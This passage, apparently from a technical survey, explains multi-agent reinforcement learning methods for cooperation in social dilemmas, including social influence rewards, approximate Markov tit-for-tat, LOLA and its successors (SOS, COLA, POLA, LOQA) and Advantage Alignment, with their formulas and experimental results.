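The left-hand distribution gives co-player $j$'s action probabilities given the action agent $k$ took. The right-hand one averages those probabilities over every action $k$ could have taken, weighting each by how likely $k$ was to take it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero if $j$ would have behaved the same way whatever $k$ did.

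In the basic version, the experimenters read these probabilities directly from the co-players' networks and had the influencers move first. A more realistic version gives each agent a second network that learns to predict every agent's next action. The agent feeds this network actions it did not take and compares the predictions. It earns the reward only for influencing co-players it can see, because its predictions about them are more accurate. Neither version requires agents to see each other's rewards, as inequity aversion does.

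These are the final group rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, co-players' policies known | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model of co-players | 392 | 588 |

No single version of the influence agent outperforms inequity aversion in both games, although Jaques and colleagues write that influence outperforms it. The version with the learned model scores higher than inequity aversion only in Cleanup, and the other two only in Harvest. The scores for their own agents also come from the best settings they found, with five runs each. They excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because an idle agent makes it easier for the others to harvest sustainably, which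 inflates the total.

Their control condition, in which agents had the same prediction network but received no reward for influence, bears more directly on whether prediction is enough. These agents did better than agents without the network, but consistently worse than agents rewarded for influence. Jaques and colleagues suggest that learning to predict others may help an agent form a better internal representation of the game, since the two networks share their first layers. If so, prediction helped with training, and the agents need not have used it strategically.

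Influence led to cooperation partly by giving other agents information. One influencer in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Agents that couldn't see the apples could then tell from its movements whether there were any.

But influence need not benefit the agent being influenced, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. In a small test game, one agent was trapped in a box while another could either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. Ordinary learners never opened the box, but agents rewarded for influence did so in 88% of episodes. Opening it happened to be the action that most changed the trapped agent's behaviour, and their reward did not take that agent's welfare into account.

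In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an influence reward can favour defection over cooperation. Suppose a co-player cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% of the time after defection. If the agent cooperates half the time, both of its moves earn the same influence reward, 0.37. If it cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns only 0.025, because cooperation is already its usual move, while defecting earns 1.24. With a large enough $\beta$, the reward would give a cooperative agent an incentive to defect occasionally against a reciprocating partner. The rewards would also be the same if the co-player's responses were reversed, so that it usually cooperated after defection and defected after cooperation.

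Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids this problem, because a listener trained only on the game's reward can ignore messages that don't help it. In their experiments, agents that were influenced more also got more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They add that this may depend on repeated interaction, in which a speaker that misleads others loses its influence.

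### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote the reciprocal rule by hand and used learning to supply its parts. They had reason to doubt that learning alone would produce the rule. They had trained policy-gradient learners with a one-round memory on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. These learners could represent tit-for-tat or Pavlov, and their games began as if both players had just cooperated, but they reliably cooperated only when the temptation payoff was so low that the game was no longer a dilemma.

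In a grid world, copying the co-player's last move is useless, because no single move is cooperative or uncooperative. *Approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT) avoids this problem by training two sets of policies in self-play before the real game starts. Agents learn selfish policies from their own rewards and cooperative policies from the sum of both players' rewards.

During the game, the amTFT agent starts with the cooperative policy. After every step it computes a *debit*, the amount its co-player stood to gain by not cooperating:

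$$D_t = Q^2(s, a^2) - Q^2(s, \pi^C_2(s)).$$

Here $a^2$ is the action the co-player took, $\pi^C_2(s)$ is the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, and $Q^2$ is the co-player's expected return if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the debit by simulating the game many times, half from the actual action and half from the cooperative one, and comparing the co-player's average reward between the two halves.

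The agent sums the debits, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to its selfish policy for $k$ steps, with $k$ chosen so that the co-player loses more than it gained. The agent then returns to cooperation, whatever the co-player did in the meantime.

With the usual payoff table, Pavlov's single round of punishment narrowly fails to deter cheating. Two rounds reduce the cheater's return by $\gamma + \gamma^2$, which is more than the 1 gained by cheating if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. The amTFT agent calculates how long the punishment must last in a given game. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a co-player that knows everything about an ideal amTFT agent does best by cooperating while the agent is cooperating. The proof assumes that losing cooperation for long enough reduces the co-player's return by more than the largest gain from one deviation, and that the co-player can't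 do better than its own selfish policy during the punishment.

In the Coin Game, they played each strategy against the others 1,000 times. The average reward to the strategy in each row was:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Defector** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A player facing amTFT earns about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. The amTFT agent loses 14 against a defector because the defector can cheat it again each time it forgives and returns to cooperation.

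A comparison with another strategy, modelled on grim trigger, shows that it matters *what* the agent predicts. Once its co-player took any action that the cooperative policy would not have chosen, this strategy defected for the rest of the game. It averaged 2 against itself, no better than pure defection, because there are often several equally good routes to a coin and it treated every unexpected step as a defection. amTFT adds no debit for an unexpected step that gains the co-player nothing.

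Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent in the Coin Game. The learner came to cooperate, whereas learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. The amTFT agent has no model of how its co-player learns. Like the fixed reciprocators in the reputation experiments, it makes cooperation the most rewarding strategy, so an ordinary independent learner learns to cooperate.

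The method works only if the agent has both players' rewards during training, can simulate the game, and knows what counts as cooperation. If several ways of cooperating divide the gains differently, someone has to choose among them first, and Lerer and Peysakhovich leave that problem open.

An agent can reciprocate without predicting its co-player's moves. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built agents for games in which the co-player's actions are partly hidden. These agents decide whether to cooperate using only their own past rewards. However, they can't easily tell a hostile act from an unlucky one, and Peysakhovich and Lerer discuss the need to consider intentions as well as consequences.

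### Answering in kind, by degrees

The amTFT agent is either cooperating or punishing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, made both the estimate of the co-player and the reply a matter of degree. They trained a cooperative policy $\pi^c$ and a defecting policy $\pi^d$ and mixed the two,

$$\pi^{w} = w\,\pi^c + (1-w)\,\pi^d,$$

where $w$ is the *cooperation degree*. They then trained a recurrent network on recorded games to tell which of the two policies a co-player was using. Although the network had only seen the extremes, its output rose almost linearly with $w$ when they tested it on mixtures.

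During play, the agent sets its own degree of cooperation to a smoothed estimate of its co-player's, plus a small bonus. In the terms of the $b, k$ family, this is full reciprocity with a little generosity. When two such agents meet, the bonus makes each try to be slightly more cooperative than the other, so their degrees should climb until both cooperate fully. This is consistent with the self-play results, where the agents reached full cooperation in two games from every combination of starting policies, including mutual defection. If the detector underestimated cooperation by more than the bonus, both agents would instead become less cooperative until they defected.

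The agents took longer to settle in Gathering than in the Apple-Pear game. In Gathering, the main evidence of defection is how often a player fires its beam. In the Apple-Pear game, one player prefers apples and the other pears, and taking the other's favourite fruit counts as defection. The agents learned to cooperate in this game within a few episodes, because even a defector looks cooperative when it takes its own favourite fruit, which it does whenever that fruit is nearby.

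Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested their agent against a co-player that switched between full cooperation and full defection at fixed intervals. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. The detector lagged behind when the co-player switched quickly.

Wang, Hao and colleagues don't claim that the agent earned more for itself than it would have by always defecting, and in a prisoner's dilemma it presumably didn't. The co-player switched on schedule no matter how the agent treated it, so the agent gained nothing by returning its cooperation. The same detector would work equally well for exploiting the co-player, and the researchers note that a self-interested agent would play the best response to the policy it has detected. They chose a different reply because they wanted cooperation.

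### Prediction with and without concern for the partner

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tried to separate prediction from concern for the partner. Their agents use active inference, a framework with roots in neuroscience, rather than deep reinforcement learning. In effect, each agent predicts its partner's next move and tends to choose the action with the best expected payoff, putting a weight of $\lambda$ on the partner's payoff and $1 - \lambda$ on its own. An optional module estimates how cooperative and reciprocal the partner is from its behaviour, and adds a bonus for actions that reveal more about the partner. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

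Two selfish agents ($\lambda = 0$) never cooperated with each other over 100 rounds, and adding the module to both did not change this. With the module and $\lambda = 0.6$, both players cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that prediction cannot replace valuing the partner's outcomes.

This comparison is less informative than it looks because the agents planned only one round ahead. Over a single round, the selfish agents had no payoff-based reason to cooperate, whatever they predicted the others would do.

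The experiments with longer planning are a fairer test. Agents with $\lambda = 0.3$ cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner in 47% of rounds when they planned one round ahead, and in 95% when they planned two. With these payoffs, concern for the partner shouldn't be necessary. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff in the current round by at most 2, and raises its best possible payoff in the next round from 1 to 5. A selfish agent that predicted tit-for-tat correctly and looked two rounds ahead would cooperate now and plan to defect in the next round. Because it makes a new plan every round, it would keep cooperating.

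When the partner had the same $\lambda$ as the agent and planned only one round ahead, longer planning by the agent slightly reduced cooperation. At $\lambda = 0.4$, mutual cooperation fell from 53% of rounds to 46% as the agent's horizon went from one round to three. These partners barely responded to the agent's last move, so cooperating now did little to increase their later cooperation. Prediction and foresight together are enough for an agent to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates, but they don't make a partner reciprocate.

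Prediction did help agents that already cared somewhat about each other. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the module raised mutual cooperation from 29% to 53%. But it did not protect agents that cared a lot. An agent with $\lambda = 0.6$ kept cooperating with a selfish partner and earned 5 points less than that partner in nearly every round. The module could track what the partner was like, but because $\lambda$ was fixed, the agent could not withdraw its cooperation in response.

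Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, supply such a means. Their agent predicts how its co-player will respond to each of its own possible actions. It can't see the co-player's rewards, so it evaluates the predicted outcome with its own Q-function and the roles reversed, as if it were standing in the co-player's place:

$$Q^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha^C\, Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i), \qquad Q^D = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) - \alpha^D\, Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i),$$

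where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted response. Training on $Q^C$ gives a cooperative policy, and training on $Q^D$ gives one that tries to harm the co-player. The agent switches between the two by a simplified version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule.

Morri and colleagues report that a single agent of this kind can induce cooperation in standard learners that would otherwise defect. They tested the method on games including the iterated prisoner's dilemma and a small version of Cleanup. The method handles two players, and the role reversal makes sense only if both have the same actions and similar incentives. They regard an internal model of the other player as fundamental to learning when to cooperate. Yet both policies use the same model and differ only in a plus or minus sign, and the designers wrote the rule that chooses between them.

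### What a best response leaves out

A designer can also put reciprocity into the reward. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reciprocate while playing alongside selfish learners, and the groups reached better outcomes in two-player and five-player games. Morri and colleagues describe the mechanism as an intrinsic reward based on an estimate of how sociable the co-player is. Here too, the reason to reciprocate came from outside the game's payoffs.

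An agent that only plays best responses has no reason to return a favour, because doing so lowers its own payoff as long as the co-player's policy stays the same, and computing a best response to a predicted policy assumes that it does. Such an agent still makes a good partner for a reciprocator, since it will learn that cooperating raises its own payoff. But if two such agents start out defecting, each correctly predicts that the other will defect, and defects in response. More accurate models would make them more certain of their predictions but would not lead them to cooperate.

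Co-players that learn change their policies over time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists this drift as one of the main difficulties of opponent modelling, because some of the agent's data come from policies its co-players no longer use. Another is that all the agents model one another at once, so each may have to predict what the others predict about it. Tracking the drift faster reduces the prediction error but doesn't change the best response to a defector. Learning-aware agents, such as those of Foerster and colleagues, instead treat the drift as something they can influence.

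## How can an agent calculate its effect on another agent's learning?

A reciprocating player that learned only from its own payoff lowered its reciprocity, $k$, because its gradient had no term for the effect of $k$ on what its co-player learns next. Foerster and colleagues add this term in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA). Most later methods repair or replace one part of LOLA's formula.

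### From looking ahead to an update rule

Where an independent learner raises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, a LOLA agent raises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its return after the co-player has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the co-player is an independent learner with learning rate $\eta$, so that

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

If the step is small, the change in agent 1's return is roughly the step multiplied by the slope (a first-order Taylor expansion):

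$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

Agent 1 then differentiates this with respect to its own parameters, on which the step $\Delta\theta^2$ also depends. The result is the direction in which a LOLA agent moves:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1}_{\text{ordinary gradient}} + \underbrace{\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

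The shaping term has three factors:

- $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ is what agent 1 would gain from each possible change in the co-player's policy.
- $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ is how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which the co-player learns. It consists of second derivatives, which is why Foerster and colleagues call the whole term a second-order correction.
- $\eta$ is how far the co-player moves in one step.

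The expanded objective also depends on $\theta^1$ through $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$. Foerster and colleagues drop this dependence to concentrate on shaping.

In the $b, k$ example, with a co-player that cooperates at rate $q$, the payoffs were $V^1 = -(b + kq) + 2q$ and $V^2 = -q + 2(b + kq)$. Each factor is now a single number:

| | For $k$ | For $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $-q$ | $-1$ |
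| Agent 1's gain from more cooperation by the co-player | $2 - k$ | $2 - k$ |
| Effect on the co-player's gradient, $2k - 1$ | 2 | 0 |
| Shaping term | $2(2 - k)\,\eta$ | 0 |

Suppose $b = 0$, $k = 0$, $q = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The ordinary gradient on $k$ is −0.2 and the shaping term is 0.4, so the total is +0.2 and agent 1 starts to reciprocate. The gradient on $b$ stays at −1 because unconditional cooperation doesn't change what the co-player learns. LOLA therefore raises only conditional cooperation.

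The amount of cooperation depends on $\eta$. If agent 1 keeps using this rule and both agents move in small steps at the same speed, they settle at $k = 1/2$ and $q = 3\eta$, as long as $\eta$ is below one third. At $\eta = 0.1$, the co-player cooperates 30% of the time and its average payoff, $(2k - 1)q$, is zero. If $\eta$ is above one third, the co-player learns to cooperate every time. A LOLA agent that assumes too small a step therefore underestimates how much cooperation its reciprocity can produce.

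### What LOLA agents learned

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a memory-one policy and a discount factor of 0.96. Each agent received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 when they could calculate returns exactly, and they played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for the independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and their probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

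Foerster and colleagues also mixed the learning rules. They included a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player is a LOLA agent instead of an independent learner. These are the average payoffs to the agent in each row:

| | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
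| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

An agent earned more with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever of the three learning rules its co-player used. The independent learner also benefited from being shaped, earning −1.54 against LOLA and −1.99 against another independent learner. Second-order LOLA did worse than LOLA against both independent learners and LOLA agents, and Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that agents have no reason to move to higher orders. This evidence comes from one game and one step size. Foerster and colleagues also leave open whether a co-player could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradient methods do.

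In a tournament against four older learning algorithms, with 1,000 episodes of 200 steps for each pairing, LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It finished near the middle in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two LOLA agents playing matching pennies nearly always converged on the equilibrium, in which both choose heads half the time, while independent learners using exact gradients never did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent avoids exploiting the other agent's bias because doing so would make it exploitable after the other's next learning step. If this is right, the same term leads to reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma and caution in matching pennies, and has no built-in preference for cooperation.

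The Coin Game needs recurrent neural networks and sampled gradients. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The pair's total reward rises by 1 when an agent picks up a coin of its own colour and falls by 1 when it picks up the other colour, so a pair of LOLA agents averaged about 0.6 per coin out of a possible 1.

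All of these agents could read their co-player's parameters. When LOLA agents had to estimate the parameters from the co-player's moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, or 0.2 per coin.

### When both agents are shaping

A LOLA agent's prediction is wrong when it faces another LOLA agent, because it predicts the step of an independent learner. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which both agents suffer as a result. Two riders face opposite directions on a tandem and push with forces $x$ and $y$. Their costs are

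$$(x + y)^2 - 2x \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x + y)^2 - 2y,$$

so each likes to pedal forwards but both lose if their forces don't cancel out. Independent learners settle where $x + y = 1$, and if they push equally hard, each has a cost of 0. Two LOLA agents with a learning rate of 0.1 settle at $x + y = 4/3$, with a cost of 0.44 each. Each pushes harder because it predicts that the other will learn to ease off, but the other is relying on the same prediction. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. LOLA can even move agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached.

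Their repair starts from an older method they call LookAhead. A LookAhead agent predicts the co-player's next step but treats that step as fixed, so its gradient has no shaping term. In the $b, k$ example, the co-player's next step lowers $q$ from 0.2 to 0.1, and the LookAhead gradient on $k$ is −0.1, so the agent learns to reciprocate less even though it predicted the co-player's step correctly. LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although Letcher and colleagues prove that the method converges to stable fixed points if it starts near them and takes small enough steps.

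*Stable Opponent Shaping* (SOS) adds a fraction $p$ of the shaping term back to LookAhead. In the example, this makes the gradient on $k$ equal to $-0.1 + 0.4p$, which is positive when $p$ is above one quarter. At every step, SOS reduces $p$ if shaping would make the players' combined update point against the LookAhead update. It also shrinks $p$ towards zero when the ordinary gradients are small, which happens near a fixed point. SOS matched LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and always outperformed it in the tandem game. It keeps LookAhead's guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't determine which fixed point the players reach, and SOS still treats the co-player as an independent learner.

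Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, correct that assumption. One could give each agent a model of a LOLA agent, then a model of an agent with that model, and so on. But these predictions need not settle down. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, each extra level roughly doubles the predicted step. COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, instead looks for a pair of update rules, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are correct about each other:

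$$f_1 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1 + f_1, \theta^2).$$

Two neural networks represent the rules. Before the agents start learning, the method trains the networks to make the two sides of each equation as close as possible across many pairs of policies.

Willi and colleagues prove that agents with consistent rules, which correctly predict how the other agent will learn, can also leave the stable fixed points of the tandem game. LOLA's wrong assumption, which researchers had suspected of causing its arrogance, is therefore not the whole explanation.

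COLA works with a wider range of assumed learning rates, called look-ahead rates. In the Ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes to split 10 dollars either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and the other can refuse an unequal split, leaving both with nothing. If the responder is an independent learner, it learns to accept, because 2 dollars is better than none, and the proposer then learns to offer the unequal split. A responder that shapes the proposer's learning can gain by refusing, since refusals teach the proposer to offer equal splits. But the proposer can also shape the responder by offering equal splits less often, which gives the responder more practice in accepting unequal ones. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA consistently reached the equal split, while LOLA and SOS did not.

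In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods that Willi and colleagues tested learned to defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. This fits the $b, k$ calculation, where the co-player's cooperation shrinks with $\eta$. At a rate of 1, COLA came close to the best total payoff. Their introduction denies that it found tit-for-tat, while their results describe a noisy version of it. The networks also satisfied the consistency equations less well in this game than in the others, so the result is only partly a test of consistency. (Looking many learning steps ahead is no simple cure either, since two such agents can both try to extort each other and fail.)

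### The same policy in different parameters

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a different flaw in LOLA. Even when the agent is right about its co-player, its update depends on which parameters describe a policy as well as on the policy itself.

The $b, k$ example shows this. Let $b = 0.3$, $k = 0$, $q = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, so that agent 1 cooperates 30% of the time whatever has happened. LOLA pushes $b$ down at a rate of 1 and $k$ up at a rate of 0.2, so the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperates, $b + k$, falls at a rate of 0.8. The same policy can also be described directly by two probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the co-player's possible last moves. LOLA then raises the probability of cooperating after cooperation at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the probability of cooperating after defection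 at a rate of 1.2. Agent 1 therefore becomes less likely to return cooperation under the first description but more likely under the second, even though the policy and the game are the same.

Neural networks make this worse because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with agents that remembered only the previous round, running each setting 20 times. When the parameters were the log-odds of the five probabilities of cooperating, well-tuned LOLA agents always found tit-for-tat. When the policy was a neural network, they failed to find it if the gains from cooperation were too small. When the researchers mixed the five parameters using an invertible formula, LOLA never found tit-for-tat, even though every policy was still available.

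Their own method, POLA (proximal LOLA), measures the size of a learning step by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Agent 1 chooses the new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$V^1(\pi, \hat\pi^2(\pi)) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi^1 \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $D$ measures how differently the old and new policies act, and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ sets the price of changing. The predicted co-player policy, $\hat\pi^2(\pi)$, comes from the same kind of calculation. It maximises the co-player's return against $\pi$, minus a penalty for moving away from the co-player's present policy. Because nothing in either formula refers to parameters, two descriptions of the same policy lead to the same update, provided that the best choice is unique. LOLA is an approximation to POLA that replaces each objective by its slope and measures distance between parameters.

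The exact update usually can't be calculated, so practical versions of POLA approximate each update with many small gradient steps. With a one-round memory, POLA also found tit-for-tat with neural networks, and usually with the mixed parameters. But the test for tit-for-tat was lenient. Agents passed if they earned over 80% of the best possible reward and cooperated less than 65% of the time after a defection. An agent that always returns cooperation and cooperates 60% of the time after a defection would pass. Its $k$ would be 0.4, which is too little reciprocity to deter cheating when cooperating gives the co-player twice what the cooperator gives up.

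The experiment with longer memory is more convincing. The agents saw the full history of the game, and cooperating gave the other agent twice as much reward as the cooperator gave up. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a player that always defects, while LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally.

In a three-by-three Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score, while LOLA agents soon learned to defect. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues caution that this LOLA result is not directly comparable with the 80% that Foerster and colleagues reported. POLA agents that had to learn a model of their co-player's policy did only slightly worse than those with direct access to it. POLA takes a lot of computation because each update usually requires many simulated games.

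### Acting through the co-player's values

The methods so far simulate a learning step. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replace the simulated step with an assumption about how the co-player chooses its actions. They assume that an action becomes more likely as the co-player's Q-value for it rises:

$$\hat\pi^2(a^2 \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s, a^2)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q^2(s, a')}.$$

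These Q-values depend on how agent 1 will respond. If agent 1 starts to retaliate, defection becomes less valuable to the co-player and the formula predicts less of it. Agent 1 can therefore differentiate the co-player's predicted policy with respect to its own parameters. With $A^1_t$ as its *advantage*, meaning how much better a step is than expected, its gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\big(\log \pi^1(a^1_t \mid s_t) + \log \hat\pi^2(a^2_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

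The first logarithm gives the ordinary policy gradient. The second makes the co-player's actions more likely when they have coincided with good results for agent 1.

In the $b, k$ example, a very patient co-player values cooperating $2k - 1$ more than defecting. The formula predicts that the co-player will cooperate with probability $q$, which is 27% at $k = 0$ and 73% at $k = 1$. The effect of $k$ on this prediction is $2q(1 - q)$, while the corresponding effect in LOLA is $2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. LOQA therefore needs no learning rate, and the effect shrinks as the co-player becomes almost certain to cooperate or to defect.

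In the three-by-three Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for pure cooperators. Against a player that always defects, LOQA averaged −0.05 and POLA scored −0.03, but POLA took 8 hours to train, compared with 2 for LOQA.

On larger boards, an agent must take several deliberate steps to retaliate, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. Every LOQA run reached a demanding standard on boards up to six by six, and all but one did on a seven-by-seven board. No POLA run reached it on any board larger than three by three. Aghajohari and colleagues ran POLA with its published settings but raised LOQA's batch size for this test, so the comparison may favour their method somewhat.

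They also report that LOQA's policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can deteriorate once both agents always cooperate. The agents then get little practice in responding to defection and become less likely to retaliate.

### Advantage Alignment, term by term

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify the idea further. An ordinary policy-gradient agent makes an action more likely in proportion to its own advantage, $A^1_t$. They keep the rest of the algorithm and replace that number with

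$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{j<t} \gamma^{\,t-j} A^1_j\Big) A^2_t.$$

- $A^1_t$ is what the agent gains now, compared with what it expected.
- The sum in brackets records how the game has gone for the agent so far, with older steps counting for less.
- $A^2_t$ is what the *co-player* gains from the present step, compared with what it expected.
- $\beta$ is how closely the co-player's choices follow its values, and sets the weight of shaping.

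The added term favours actions that help the co-player when the game has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the co-player when it has gone badly.

Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever has happened before. Each expects 0.5 per round. Agent 1's advantage averages +1 in a round where the co-player cooperated and −1 where it defected. In the same way, agent 1's own cooperation gives the co-player an average advantage of +1, and its defection −1. Cooperating gives agent 1 itself an advantage of −0.5. After a round in which the co-player cooperated, the modified advantage of cooperating is therefore

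$$-0.5 + \beta\gamma^2,$$

and after a defection it is $-0.5 - \beta\gamma^2$. If $\beta\gamma^2$ is above one half, agent 1 learns to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found policies close to tit-for-tat in their experiments, which used networks that saw the full history.

The formula adds the co-player's advantage, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own, just as a designer can create a social reward by adding $w$ times the co-player's payoff. But the weight in this formula rises and falls with how well the agent itself does, and it can become negative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to language models, notes that a negative weight makes the term oppose any update that would help the co-player.

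Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term is the same as Advantage Alignment's, apart from a scaling factor at each past step. LOLA's term also multiplies the two agents' advantages, under stricter conditions on the policies. They also prove that Advantage Alignment preserves every Nash equilibrium, whereas LOLA does not. This protects cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term does not move players away from it once their policies have fully converged there.

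The method also worked in larger games. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), a version of the paper under review, describes a negotiation in which two agents bid for items worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Agents trained with PPO bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents began by bidding high, then gradually left each other the items the other valued more. A player that always bids high could not exploit them.

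In a seven-player harvesting game, five copies of the best Advantage Alignment agent played alongside two exploiters. The agent scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the score of a baseline trained to exploit others. All the other methods scored much lower. The researchers picked the best of ten trained agents before the final test, following the rules of an earlier contest, so the score doesn't show how reliably training succeeds.

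With more than two players, the agent's response becomes less precise. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) uses a many-player version in a simulation of climate investment. The sum in brackets still measures only how well the agent has done, and it multiplies the advantages of all the co-players. If one of them harms the agent, the shaping term also penalizes actions that benefit the others.

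### Rewards that do the shaping

An agent can also shape its co-players by rewarding them. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes what the agent observes and what the others do, and returns a reward for each of the other agents. The agent adjusts this function to raise its own extrinsic reward, taking into account how the rewards it gives will change the recipients' behaviour.

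Suppose agent 1 always defects in the prisoner's dilemma but gives its co-player an extra reward of $m$ for each cooperative move. The co-player's gradient on $q$ is then $-1 + m$, so it learns to cooperate if $m$ is above 1. Each cooperative move increases agent 1's reward by 2. Even if $m were deducted from agent 1's own reward, any $m$ between 1 and 2 would leave both agents better off than mutual defection.

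The gradient on $m$ has the same structure as LOLA's shaping term. It multiplies agent 1's gain from the co-player's cooperation by the effect of $m$ on the co-player's next learning step. The method does not treat paying as another action in the game because the benefit comes only after the recipient has learned from the payment. An agent that judged payments by what followed in the same episode could miss that benefit.

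*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) changes the shaping agent's reward instead. Its agent, the Reciprocator, keeps an *influence balance* $B$ for each co-player, which records how much that co-player's actions have raised or lowered the Reciprocator's expected return compared with a baseline. At each step it receives an intrinsic reward of

$$B(t-1) \times \text{(effect of the present actions on the co-player's expected return)}$$

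on top of its extrinsic reward. It gains by helping a co-player that has helped it and by hurting one that has hurt it. The purpose is to teach, because a co-player that learns from its own return should come to repeat whatever the Reciprocator repays.

This is nearly the same product as in Advantage Alignment, but the Reciprocator keeps a separate balance for each co-player, so it can direct its response at the one responsible. The product also serves as an intrinsic social reward written by a designer, like inequity aversion. The Reciprocator uses this reward to influence its co-players' learning, whereas the incentive-giving agents choose which rewards to give by modelling how others learn.

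### What each method must know

| Method | About the co-player's policy | About its rewards | About how it learns or chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters, or an estimate from its moves | Its return, or its rewards in sampled games | One independent learning step, with a known rate |
| SOS | Its parameters | Its return for any pair of policies | As LOLA; also both players' gradients, to set $p$ |
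| COLA | Its parameters | Its return for any pair of policies | An update consistent with the agent's own |
| POLA | Its policy, in any parameters, or a model learned from its moves | Its rewards, and a simulator of the game | It improves its return while limiting changes in its behaviour |
| LOQA | Its actions | Its Q-values, or an estimate of them | It chooses actions by their Q-values |
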